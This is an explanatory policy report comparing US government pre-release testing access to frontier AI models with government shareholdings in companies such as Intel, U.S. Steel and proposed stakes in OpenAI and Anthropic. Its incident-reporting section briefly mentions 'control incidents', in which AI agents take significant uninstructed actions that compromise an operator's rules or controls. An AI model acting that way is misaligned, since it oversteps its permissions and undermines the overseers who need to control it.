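# Government access to frontier AI developers compared with government shareholding

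## What are access rights and equity stakes, and what counts as influence?

A government that wants a say in how private companies build artificial intelligence can own part of the companies or hold rights to examine what they make. In 2026 the United States held such rights and was discussing ownership. The companies discussed here are frontier developers, also called AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability.

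In May, the US Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, announced that it would evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their public release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements earlier, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (EO 14409), which set up a voluntary framework for government access to certain models before release. That week, reports emerged that officials and OpenAI were discussing a government shareholding (Engadget, *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*). By July, the stake under discussion was 5%, according to *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026), which cited the *Financial Times*.

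Access can mean anything from reading a summary of test results to running a model with its safety features switched off, and an equity stake can carry a veto or only a financial interest. How the two compare therefore depends mostly on the terms of the particular arrangements.

Five public bodies hold or use the powers at issue:

- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models by agreement with developers. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with an order that federal agencies write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence".
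- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals-intelligence agency. Under EO 14409 its director decides which models are "covered frontier models", meaning that their hacking ability passes a classified threshold.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, licenses exports of sensitive technology. It can send one company an "is-informed letter", a notice that the company needs a licence for a named item.
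- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models before deployment under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.
- The EU AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

### Access, information and approval

An access right entitles a government to use and test a model, or to inspect the systems around it. Officials conduct a pre-release review when they do this before customers or the public can use the model. An information right entitles a government to be told or shown something, such as test results, incidents or plans. The government then depends on what others chose to measure and how frankly they report it. An approval right lets its holder forbid a decision or make it wait for consent.

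EO 14409 provides only for access. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, participating developers let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The same section expressly authorizes no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. If government testers find something alarming on day 20, they can tell the developer and their superiors, but the order gives them no power to hold the model back. Some officials had earlier likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. But companies need approval from the FDA, the US drug regulator, before they can sell a new medicine, and the order creates no such requirement for AI models.

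Incident reporting shows the difference between an information right and a voluntary request. In October 2026 CAISI, the NSA and the US cyber-defence agency CISA published ten practices for incidents during AI training and testing. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should meet any legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA. Where that duty applies, CISA has an information right. Developers should also voluntarily report "control incidents", in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or controls. A lab can decline this second request, so it gives the agencies no information right.

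The clearest recent US example of an approval right is the government's golden share in U.S. Steel. A golden share is a special share that lets a government veto specified decisions, whatever fraction of the company it owns. The US government obtained this one in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The decisions it can block include reductions in committed capital, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), and factory closures and relocations, according to *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025).

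Approval rights over AI probably depend more on access or information than approval rights over steel mills do. A plant closure is easy to recognise, but the release of a dangerous AI model may not be, so an official with a veto over releases would still need some way to tell which ones to block.

### The parts of a shareholding

An equity stake is ownership of shares in a company. Depending on the rights attached to the shares, it can give the holder money (such as dividends), votes, board seats, information and vetoes. A company can grant any of these without the others, and recent American deals have granted nearly opposite combinations.

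In August 2025, Intel announced the government's $8.9 billion purchase of a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker. The government received no board seat and no governance or information rights. It also promised to vote with Intel's board on matters that need shareholder approval, with limited exceptions. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* valued the holding at roughly $41 billion in October 2026, but the increase in value gave the government no more say in the company.

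One term of the Intel deal does bear on whether the company sells control of its foundry business, which manufactures chips. The government holds a warrant, the right to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, that it can use only if Intel's ownership of the foundry business falls below 51%. The warrant doesn't let the government veto a sale. But when Intel's shares trade above $20, a sale that took Intel below 51% would let the government buy shares below the market price at the other shareholders' expense, which gives Intel's management a reason to hesitate.

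The government has control rights at U.S. Steel without a large shareholding. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) delegated the golden share's consent powers to an under secretary of commerce and appointed a Commerce Department lawyer as a director.

Proposals for AI labs cover the same range. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants the largest AI companies to pay a one-time 50% tax in stock. His plan would give the government voting rights and board seats, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes nearly the opposite, with a separate public fund holding the shares and its votes capped or suspended. He argues that the state should bargain for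 model-safety testing by offering public computing power, contracts or other support. On that view, a government could own 5% of a lab and test its models, but its shares would have little to do with its access for testing.

The percentage in a headline therefore determines how much of the money goes to the government, but very little about control. Mint counted 43 US government deals for shares or warrants since Trump's second term began, many with custom structures, so there is no standard set of rights that comes with a government stake.

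### Contract, statute and request

Governments get these rights by contract, by statute, or in practice by asking.

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and only to its terms. The CAISI agreements, the Intel purchase and the national security agreement behind the U.S. Steel golden share all required a company's consent, though Nippon Steel consented because it needed approval for a $14.1 billion takeover. A statute applies without consent, even to labs that object to it or are founded after it passes, which is the main attraction of the EU's approach. US export-control law is also statutory, and it lets officials require a company to obtain a licence without its agreement.

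EO 14409 mostly works like an offer of a contract, although it can look like law. An executive order is the president's instruction to federal agencies, and this one instructs them to design a framework that developers may join. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalized the framework in August and had not published it by September, so outsiders cannot easily check what participating developers have promised.

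Officials can also make informal requests. No rule obliges a company to agree, but it considers what else the government could do to it. In June 2026, according to Ziady, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models after negotiations. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. This example plausibly influenced OpenAI, but that is a guess. Informal requests are not access rights, but they belong in this comparison because companies may treat them as if they were.

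The sources also mix. A phone call from an official who holds a contractual veto is informal in manner only.

### What counts as influence

Influence here means a change in a company's decision that would not otherwise have happened. It is hard to establish because someone has to know, or reasonably infer, what the company was going to do.

U.S. Steel is an unusually clear example of influence. In September 2025 the company told 800 workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that operations would cease in November. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the chief executive and told him that Trump would use the golden share to prevent it. Within days the company reversed course. Paoli's account of the call relies on unnamed sources who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, and U.S. Steel presented the outcome as a "solution" it was pleased to have found. But the influence is hard to deny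 because the company had already announced the shutdown before it reversed course.

Intel was already spending more than $100 billion on expanding its US factories when the government bought its stake. Continued construction would therefore not by itself be evidence that the shareholding had influenced the company.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but the number of evaluations doesn't show whether they influenced developers. NIST credits its agreements with driving "voluntary product improvements" but doesn't name any in its announcement. To attribute an improvement to CAISI, we would need to know what the developer would have released without it.

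A company may drop a plan because it expects an official to object, and nobody outside will see the change. Lists of visible interventions therefore undercount influence, perhaps most of all where a right is so strong that its holder seldom has to use it. Influence under this definition can also be harmful. Axios points out that a shareholding gives the government a financial incentive to help AI companies grow. If an official rushed out a risky model to raise the share price, that would count as influence because it changed a decision.

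The decisions that matter at a frontier developer are these:

- training: whether to start, continue or halt the process that produces a model
- internal use: what the company's own staff and systems may do with a model before outsiders have it
- release: when the model goes out, and in what form
- customers: who may use it, and who may use its most dangerous abilities
- safeguards: what the company builds in to prevent misuse or loss of control
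- disclosure of incidents: whom the company tells when something goes wrong, and how soon

A lever can give the government strong influence over one of these and none over another. The EO 14409 review begins shortly before release, after the developer has finished most of the training and may have used the model internally for some time. The White House request over GPT-5.6 concerned which customers would get the model first.

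The first of four measures for comparing access with ownership is what the government learns. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise block. A government that holds shares on the terms of the Intel deal has no right to see anything that other shareholders can't.

The second criterion is speed, measured against the schedule of model releases. Lutnick's call took effect within days. An owner who could exercise a right only at an annual shareholders' meeting would be too late to influence most releases.

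The third measure is whether the government can compel a company to comply, meaning that the company would break a law or a contract by refusing. Even a lawful refusal can hurt a company if it annoys someone powerful, but the company can take the chance that a threat is empty, whereas it cannot ignore a valid veto.

The last consideration is how hard the right is to remove. A new president can revoke an executive order, as Trump did with the previous administration's main AI order on his first day back in office. UK AISI's access may also depend on a foreign government. The Indian Express cites reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending a US review. In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but conceded that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about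 the permanence of any outcome". Shares seem harder to remove because the owner keeps them until it sells, though Intel warned its investors that Congress, the courts or the executive branch might find the government's purchase unauthorized or void.

### A 30-day test case

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in 30 days. Its own tests suggest, but do not prove, that the model can break into well-defended computer networks. The company believes its safeguards will hold, and nobody outside has seen the results. What can the government learn in those 30 days? Can it delay the release, stop it, or change it, for example by limiting which customers get the model or requiring stronger safeguards?

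EO 14409 handles the case awkwardly even if everyone cooperates. The developer has to come forward first, but it may not be able to tell whether the order covers its model, because the threshold is classified and, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out, there is no public definition. If the developer contacts the government on the first day and the NSA designates the model at once, a full 30-day review ends on the planned release date. The order also gives trusted partners early access after the review, so either the testers have to hurry or the release is delayed. If the developer never contacts the government, the 30 days pass without a review.

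A shareholder's position depends on the terms of its stake. A government that held shares in the lab on the same terms as the US government's stake in Intel would learn about the model's abilities when the company chose to make them public. With a director on the board, it might learn sooner if management brought the test results to the board within the month. With a golden share, it could stop the release, but only if the share's terms listed model releases among the decisions that need its consent.

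## What could a government shareholder in an AI lab find out and decide?

OpenAI's offer to the US government is mostly an offer of money. Under the plan the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026, every leading American developer would put 5% of its shares into a common fund, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*. The fund would be modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes the shares as a donation of 1% to 5%. The talks had gone on for more than a year and were still at a "conceptual" stage. The published accounts mention no voting rights, board seats or rights to information.

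The idea goes back to OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposed a "public wealth fund". According to The Decoder's summary, the fund would distribute the proceeds of AI growth directly to citizens. A company that is giving away its own stock has little reason to offer a veto with it, and even less if it mainly wants to befriend Trump or win government contracts. A discussion in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises both motives as possibilities.

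Trump was no more specific in June, when he told reporters that he wanted Americans to be partners "in this revolution". Axios describes the stakes under discussion as voluntary. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, citing Semafor, reports that officials had considered putting the shares in a sovereign wealth fund (an investment fund that a government owns) or in "Trump Accounts" (investment accounts for American children). The choice would affect control, because a fund can vote its shares as a block, while officials would probably have no shares to vote if the shares were spread across millions of children's accounts. As of July the White House had released no details, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

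### Half of every lab

Sanders's proposal is the only one with detailed control rights. His U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would levy its 50% stock tax on companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI services, data centres, computing hardware or advanced robotics. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* notes that companies would have to pay the tax in new shares, not existing ones. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, reducing an investor's 10% stake to 5%. The tax applies to each class of share separately, so a company couldn't pay it all in non-voting stock.

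A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would choose its members from lists that congressional leaders supply, with no more than four from one party. The commission would fill as many board seats as its votes could win. Its directors could put public safety or worker welfare ahead of profit, and nobody could sue them for it. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office promises that the commission would use its votes to "block decisions that hurt the American people".

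Nothing in the bill lets government staff test a model, so the commission would depend on its directors for technical information. The bill also forbids the commission to vote its shares in a way that coordinates the conduct of competing AI companies. That is a sensible antitrust precaution, but it might prevent the commission, as half-owner of every lab, from making them all hold back a dangerous capability at the same time.

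The bill went to committee on 18 June, the day Sanders introduced it, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The Congressional Research Service notes that even if it passed, companies or their shareholders might challenge its constitutionality.

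OpenAI's plan would probably need Congress too, according to SAN. The government bought into Intel without a new law. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* says the government acquired earlier stakes through the Defense Production Act, the CHIPS Act (which subsidises chipmakers) and the conversion of agency loans into shares. Analysts told Mint that the legal authority behind many of these deals is untested. Even if the government could acquire shares without a new law, a federal fund would need one to send dividends to citizens, because the Constitution allows the Treasury to pay out money only under an appropriation by Congress. That law could also specify voting and information rights, and it may be the best chance to add them.

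In October 2026, Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund" that it would own, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by half. The plan needs shareholders' approval, and Anthropic hasn't yet settled how the fund will work or who will benefit, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. The arrangement gives the government no votes. Anthropic may not get any either, because Delaware law generally stops a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary.

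Two other ideas also leave the government without shares. Anthropic has suggested a "digital dividend" funded by taxes on AI companies, according to Hindustan Times. Elon Musk has pledged one share of SpaceX, his rocket and AI company, to "every kid in America", a gift The National values at about $10.7 billion.

### What ordinary shares confer

A government with ordinary voting shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, both Delaware corporations, would have the fairly few powers that Delaware law gives shareholders. Shareholders elect directors and vote on mergers, the sale of substantially all the company's assets, and changes to the charter (the company's founding document). The board normally has to approve a merger or charter change before shareholders vote on it, so shareholders can reject these changes but can't initiate them.

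Shareholders don't vote on product releases. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts a company's business under the direction of its board, and boards leave most product decisions to management. This is reasonable because thousands of shareholders can't meet whenever a product is ready, most of them know little about it, and directors owe the company legal duties that ordinary shareholders don't. Shareholders can't take over these decisions by rewriting the bylaws. In *CA v. AFSCME* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court held that shareholders can use bylaws to regulate how a board reaches its decisions, but not to dictate what it decides on particular business questions.

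A government shareholder could also ask for a contractual veto over model releases, whatever the size of its holding. Since 2024, section 122(18) has expressly allowed a Delaware company to promise a shareholder by contract that it won't take specified actions without the shareholder's consent.

The right to inspect a company's books is of limited use to a worried government. Under section 220, a shareholder can demand to see books and records for a "proper purpose", meaning one reasonably related to its interest as a shareholder. If the company refuses or doesn't answer within five business days, the shareholder can go to the Delaware Court of Chancery, where even a quick case usually takes months.

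In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the company records that shareholders can inspect. These are now mainly the charter and bylaws, recent financial statements, minutes of meetings, and material that the board received in connection with its decisions. The shareholder must describe its purpose and the records it wants with reasonable particularity, and a court can order the company to produce more only in limited circumstances. A shareholder probably couldn't get a safety test that management never showed to the board. It probably couldn't get access to the model either, since inspecting records doesn't include running software.

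A court could also reject the government's demand because of its motive. In *Pillsbury v. Honeywell* (1971), the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled against a man who had bought shares in Honeywell, a Delaware company, to try to stop it from making munitions for the Vietnam War. The judges thought his objection was sincere but unrelated to his interests as an investor. They might have said the same of an official who feared cyberattacks. The official could reply that a disaster would badly hurt the share price, and could cite the company's own warnings. Anthropic, for example, has warned investors of an AI incident so costly that it could not get insurance against it, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

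OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and against a public benefit specified in its charter. Anthropic tells investors that this duty could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at a cost to shareholders, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

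Shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty, which outsiders can't do. Section 367 sets the threshold at 2% of the shares or, for a company listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares if that is less. At the $83 price of Anthropic's public offering, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, so the government would need far less than 5% of the company.

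Winning the case would be harder. The law protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board that read the test results, disagreed with the government about them and released the model would probably be protected.

### Who already controls the labs

Someone other than the government already holds the decisive votes at each of the leading American developers. At OpenAI, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. After the company's restructuring in October 2025, which the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed on conditions, the Foundation held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation's power over the board comes from special voting rights and depends little on the size of its stake.

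Anthropic's founders and a trust share control of the company. It began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its seven co-founders jointly hold one Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one Class T share, which elects four of the seven directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company.

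The public gets Class A shares, which together carry 49.9% of the general vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A government with 5% of the Class A shares would have about 2.5% of that vote. Even if it bought every Class A share, the founders could still outvote it, and the trust would still choose most of the board.

The founders and the trust also have limited power over each other. The trust can dismiss the chief executive only through the directors it elects, according to NDTV Profit. By Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The founders' control can also lapse. If fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share disappears. Ordinary shareholders would then have more say over the minority of directors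 that the trust doesn't choose.

Anthropic also has Class N shares, which carry almost no votes and are mostly for strategic partners. Since it already gives these shares to some of its biggest business partners, it could offer them to a government too.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this design with older ones. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta because his shares carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes in the same way at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. DeepMind has no publicly traded shares of its own, so a government that wanted 5% of the lab would also have to buy into Google's search and advertising business. The Sanders bill would address this by making such companies split off their AI businesses.

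SpaceX, which merged with the AI developer xAI, is a Texas company and gives Musk shares with extra votes. He held about 6.42 billion shares in June, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge*. At the price and valuation of that month's public offering, that was roughly half the company, not counting the extra votes.

### 5% of OpenAI, and then 50%

At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake was worth $42.6 billion. In November, investors put in about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics, citing Bloomberg. At that valuation, 5% is worth $62.5 billion.

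By a rough estimate, a government with 5% of OpenAI would have slightly fewer votes than Amazon and less than a quarter as many as Microsoft, assuming one vote per share. Investors in the March round put in $122 billion for about 14% of the company. If the Foundation and Microsoft neither bought nor sold shares, the round cut their holdings to about 22% and 23%. Issuing enough new shares to give the government 5% would cut them further, to about 21% and 22%. Amazon's $50 billion commitment would then give it between 5% and 6%, once paid in full.

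None of these votes would put a government nominee on the board, because the Foundation appoints the directors. Even Microsoft, whose holding is much larger, can't elect a director. Microsoft gets its rights to use OpenAI's technology from a commercial contract, and a government might seek access the same way. The government's 5% could decide a merger vote only if the other shareholders split almost evenly.

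Half of OpenAI would be worth $426 billion at the March valuation and $625 billion at the November one. If the company issued new shares to give the government half, the Foundation would end up with about 11% and Microsoft with just under 12%. With exactly half, the government could block any merger or charter change, but it couldn't pass one if every other shareholder voted against it.

Control of the board would depend on what kind of shares the government held. If it held half of the ordinary shares and no special rights, it would have a valuable stake, but the Foundation would still appoint the directors. The Sanders bill covers every class of share, so the fund would presumably get half of whatever stock carries the power to appoint directors. The Foundation and the commission would then have to agree on directors or ask a court to break the deadlock. Anthropic has only one Class F share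 and one Class T share, so it would apparently have to issue a second of each.

### Private briefings after a stock-market listing

Shareholders find it harder to get information privately from a company's management once the company is listed on a stock exchange. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), a listed company can't give important unpublished information to a shareholder who is likely to trade on it, unless it also tells the public. An unreleased model's ability to hack into banks would very likely count as important information.

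The company can still brief a shareholder who agrees to keep the information confidential, but insider-trading law then stops that shareholder from trading on it. A government fund that never sold its shares could accept this restriction, but one that traded AI stocks for profit would have to separate its traders from the people who received the briefings.

Regulation FD is less of an obstacle for CAISI's testers, because it is aimed at securities professionals and at shareholders who might trade, and CAISI tests models without investing in their makers. For a government that mainly wants information, buying shares in a listed lab could therefore make briefings slightly harder to arrange. This already applies to Anthropic. OpenAI has delayed its own listing, according to Nairametrics, so it can probably talk more freely with investors for now.

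### The 30-day case for three shareholders

Take again the developer with a possibly dangerous model and 30 days to go before its release.

A government that passively held 5% of the company and wasn't told the test results early could send a section 220 demand to inspect the company's records on the first day. But the company could refuse about a week later, and customers would probably have the model before a judge ruled. Shareholders would have nothing to vote on in the meantime.

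A board seat gives the government much more access to information. Directors can inspect records for any purpose reasonably related to their position, a much broader right than shareholders have, and they can ask the safety staff about their findings. If the board meets within the 30 days, the government's director can argue for a delay, but one director out of seven can't impose it.

Directors also can't simply send the test results to the NSA, because they owe the company loyalty and confidentiality. Delaware courts have sometimes let directors share information with the investor who appointed them, so the government would want a written agreement on what its nominee could share before the nominee joined the board. It would also want its nominee on the committee that oversees safety, since a director who wasn't on it might hear about the problem late. Anthropic's board has a safety and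 risk committee, which, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, had two members when the company filed for its listing.

A government with a majority holding could stop the release, provided that its shares elect the board. It could replace the directors, which might take only days if the charter lets shareholders act in writing without a meeting. More likely, it would call the chief executive, who would understand that the directors could be replaced if the company refused. The board could then postpone the release, limit it to certain customers or invite government testers in. The government would still need evaluators to tell it whether to act, because owning shares doesn't provide them.

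### The case for equity

The case for ownership is stronger than it appears from the 5% proposals. A board seat lets the government see decisions that a review just before release comes too late to affect. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. A government director who joined before Anthropic signed those contracts could have asked what the company planned to train with that computing power and what it would do if the models proved dangerous.

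A government that can get a board seat without a large holding, as at U.S. Steel, should probably do that rather than spend $42.6 billion on shares. If a lab would accept the government as an investor but refuse a government director, buying shares may be the only way to gain access.

A government would also keep its shares if a lab declined to renew a voluntary testing agreement, although its percentage would fall if the lab issued new shares and the government bought none. A government that owned 5% of OpenAI before the March round and bought nothing in it would have held about 4.3% afterward. The Sanders bill guards against this dilution by also taxing every later issue of shares.

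Outright control is the only benefit that requires a very large holding or a special class of share. With a golden share, a government must foresee which decisions will matter and list them in a contract. With a working majority, it wouldn't need to, and could respond to whatever came up, including dangers nobody had thought of when it bought in. That is a serious advantage because AI changes so fast.

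A government stake is expensive and has other drawbacks. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at Forrester Research, told Reuters that other countries might demand their own stakes before letting AI companies into their markets, Hindustan Times reports. The Decoder expects critics to object that government ownership makes a bailout more likely. A government that owned half of OpenAI would also have a financial incentive to favour growth ten times as large as if it owned 5%.

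## What have government shareholdings changed in other companies?

The size of a government's stake has not reliably predicted how much it changed. The US government apparently stopped a steel company from winding down a plant while holding a single share that pays no dividends. It held 79.9% of the insurer AIG but failed to stop bonuses that the Treasury secretary had objected to. In most cases the influence came from a veto, from conditions attached to money, or from powers that the government already had as lawmaker and regulator. The size of the stake did matter in a few cases, probably most clearly in the French state's fight with Renault in 2015.

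### Intel: shares instead of conditions

The government paid for its Intel stake with $8.9 billion it had already promised the company. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, a notice to investors, divides this into $5.7 billion of unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. The government got 433.3 million shares, but 158.7 million stay in escrow until Intel receives the Secure Enclave money.

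The Commerce Department dropped most of the conditions on Intel's grants. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August, the company no longer has to reach project milestones before it gets money, hand over part of the cash from very profitable projects, or follow workforce policies beyond what the law requires. It still can't spend the money on dividends, share buybacks or factories abroad, and it faces limits on expanding production in certain foreign countries. If it breaks those rules, it may have to repay some or all of the awards. The rules come from the CHIPS Act and would bind Intel even if the government owned no shares.

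So the government had more say over Intel's factories when it gave the company grants than it has as a large shareholder. Tierney (2025) objects in *Intel and the New State Capitalism* that taxpayers took on the risk of the investment and gave up the means of directing it.

The government's promise to vote with Intel's board helps the company's management. The government can vote as it likes only when a proposal would breach the agreement, make it harder to keep, or damage Intel's relationship with the federal government. If investors nominated rival directors who promised to finish Intel's delayed Ohio factories sooner, the government would normally have to vote against them. Intel warned its other shareholders that the arrangement would reduce their influence.

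The warrant tied to Intel's foundry business expires in August 2030 and is the only new term aimed at a particular business decision. It would work the same way if the government owned no ordinary Intel stock.

Intel's decision to sign the share agreement may be the best example of government influence over the company. On 7 August 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Tan met Trump a few days later, kept his job, and signed the agreement on 22 August. The government owned no Intel stock when it applied that pressure. Intel also told investors that the government's stake, together with its "substantial additional powers" over the laws affecting the company, could limit the deals Intel could make.

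### MP Materials: a guaranteed price and a guaranteed buyer

MP Materials is the only American company that produces rare earths from its own mine. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of its preferred stock, which normally ranks ahead of ordinary shares for payment. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the department also committed to buy up to $350 million more preferred stock and lend the company $150 million, and it received a warrant to buy shares. Mining Weekly's *MP Materials lands multibillion-dollar Pentagon deal* (2025) reports that the department would own about 15% of the company if it converted all its preferred stock and used the warrant. That would make it the largest shareholder.

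The supply terms probably did more than the shareholding. For ten years, the department guarantees MP at least $110 per kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, the material in powerful magnets. If the market price is $70, the department pays the other $40. It also promised to buy all the magnets from a new American factory, the 10X Facility, for ten years.

In *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*, Kannan, Handler and Lange (2025) credit the whole package with making a "massive expansion" of magnet production possible, so it is hard to isolate how the shares affected the decision to build the factory. But the main danger for an American magnet maker is that Chinese producers will push prices below its costs. A price floor removes that danger, but a government shareholding doesn't. MP Materials also obtained a debt commitment from JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs alongside the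 deal (MP Materials, 2025), and lenders presumably care more about a guaranteed customer than about who owns the stock.

The $400 million was also useful as cash. A government could similarly try to buy influence over an AI lab through purchase contracts that required testing, but it would have to pay far more, because OpenAI can raise money from investors much more easily than a rare-earth mine can.

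### U.S. Steel: a veto that may not have been used

The golden share in U.S. Steel gives the government no ordinary votes and no dividends, and the government can't transfer it. It carries the right to appoint one director and a list of vetoes. Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, say that besides some plant closures and any cuts to the roughly $11 billion that Nippon Steel promised to invest by 2028, the government can block:

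- a change of name or headquarters, or a move of the company's legal home abroad
- transfers of production or jobs out of the United States
- large purchases of competing American businesses
- certain decisions about idling plants, trade, labour and foreign sourcing

Once Trump leaves office, the Treasury and Commerce departments will exercise these vetoes, according to S&P Global.

The government's power over foreign takeovers backs up its share in U.S. Steel. In June 2025, the White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* kept President Biden's January prohibition of the merger in place unless the companies signed the national security agreement and continued to comply with it. If Nippon Steel breached the agreement, it would therefore risk the prohibition as well as a shareholder lawsuit.

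Accounts differ on whether the share saved the Granite City plant. The White House claims that it did. Value the Markets' *The White House says it blocked US Steel's decision* carried its statement, which described an intervention "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". U.S. Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, denies that Trump vetoed the company's plan, according to CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*. He also said in April 2026 that the share hadn't changed the company's strategy, according to Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026). Another explanation, from Manufacturing Dive, is pushback from city and union officials.

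Burritt's and the White House's accounts could both be true, because the government can threaten a veto without using it. A year after the takeover, a reporter asked Lutnick whether the government had used the share or influenced the company indirectly. "A little bit," he answered, and indicated that it had never needed to use the share formally, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*. Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts, since officials want credit for rescuing a plant and a chief executive doesn't want customers and investors to think that Washington runs his company. The timing supports the White House's account. U.S. Steel reversed its plan within days of Lutnick's call, and demand for steel is unlikely to have changed that fast. Local pushback may have helped, perhaps by bringing the plan to Lutnick's attention.

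The threat achieved less than early reports suggested, though. Granite City had made no new steel since 2023, and its workers were processing slabs from elsewhere. U.S. Steel had promised not to lay them off, so the intervention did more to keep the plant operating than to save jobs.

U.S. Steel began restarting a blast furnace in December 2025 and hired about 400 people to support it. U.S. Steel (2026) attributes the restart to customer demand, which is plausible. The golden share lets the government object to a closure, but its published terms don't let officials order the company to restart an idle furnace. Chief executive David Burritt also calls Trump's steel tariffs a "game changer", and the government could have imposed those without a golden share.

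Some of the vetoes probably change nothing. *With his ‘golden share’ in U.S. Steel, Trump turns to a mechanism* (Hult, 2025) reports that Nippon Steel's chief executive said the golden share was his company's idea and wouldn't constrain it. A company gives up little by promising not to do what it never meant to do. An AI lab might readily accept a veto over moving its headquarters abroad but fight hard against one over release dates.

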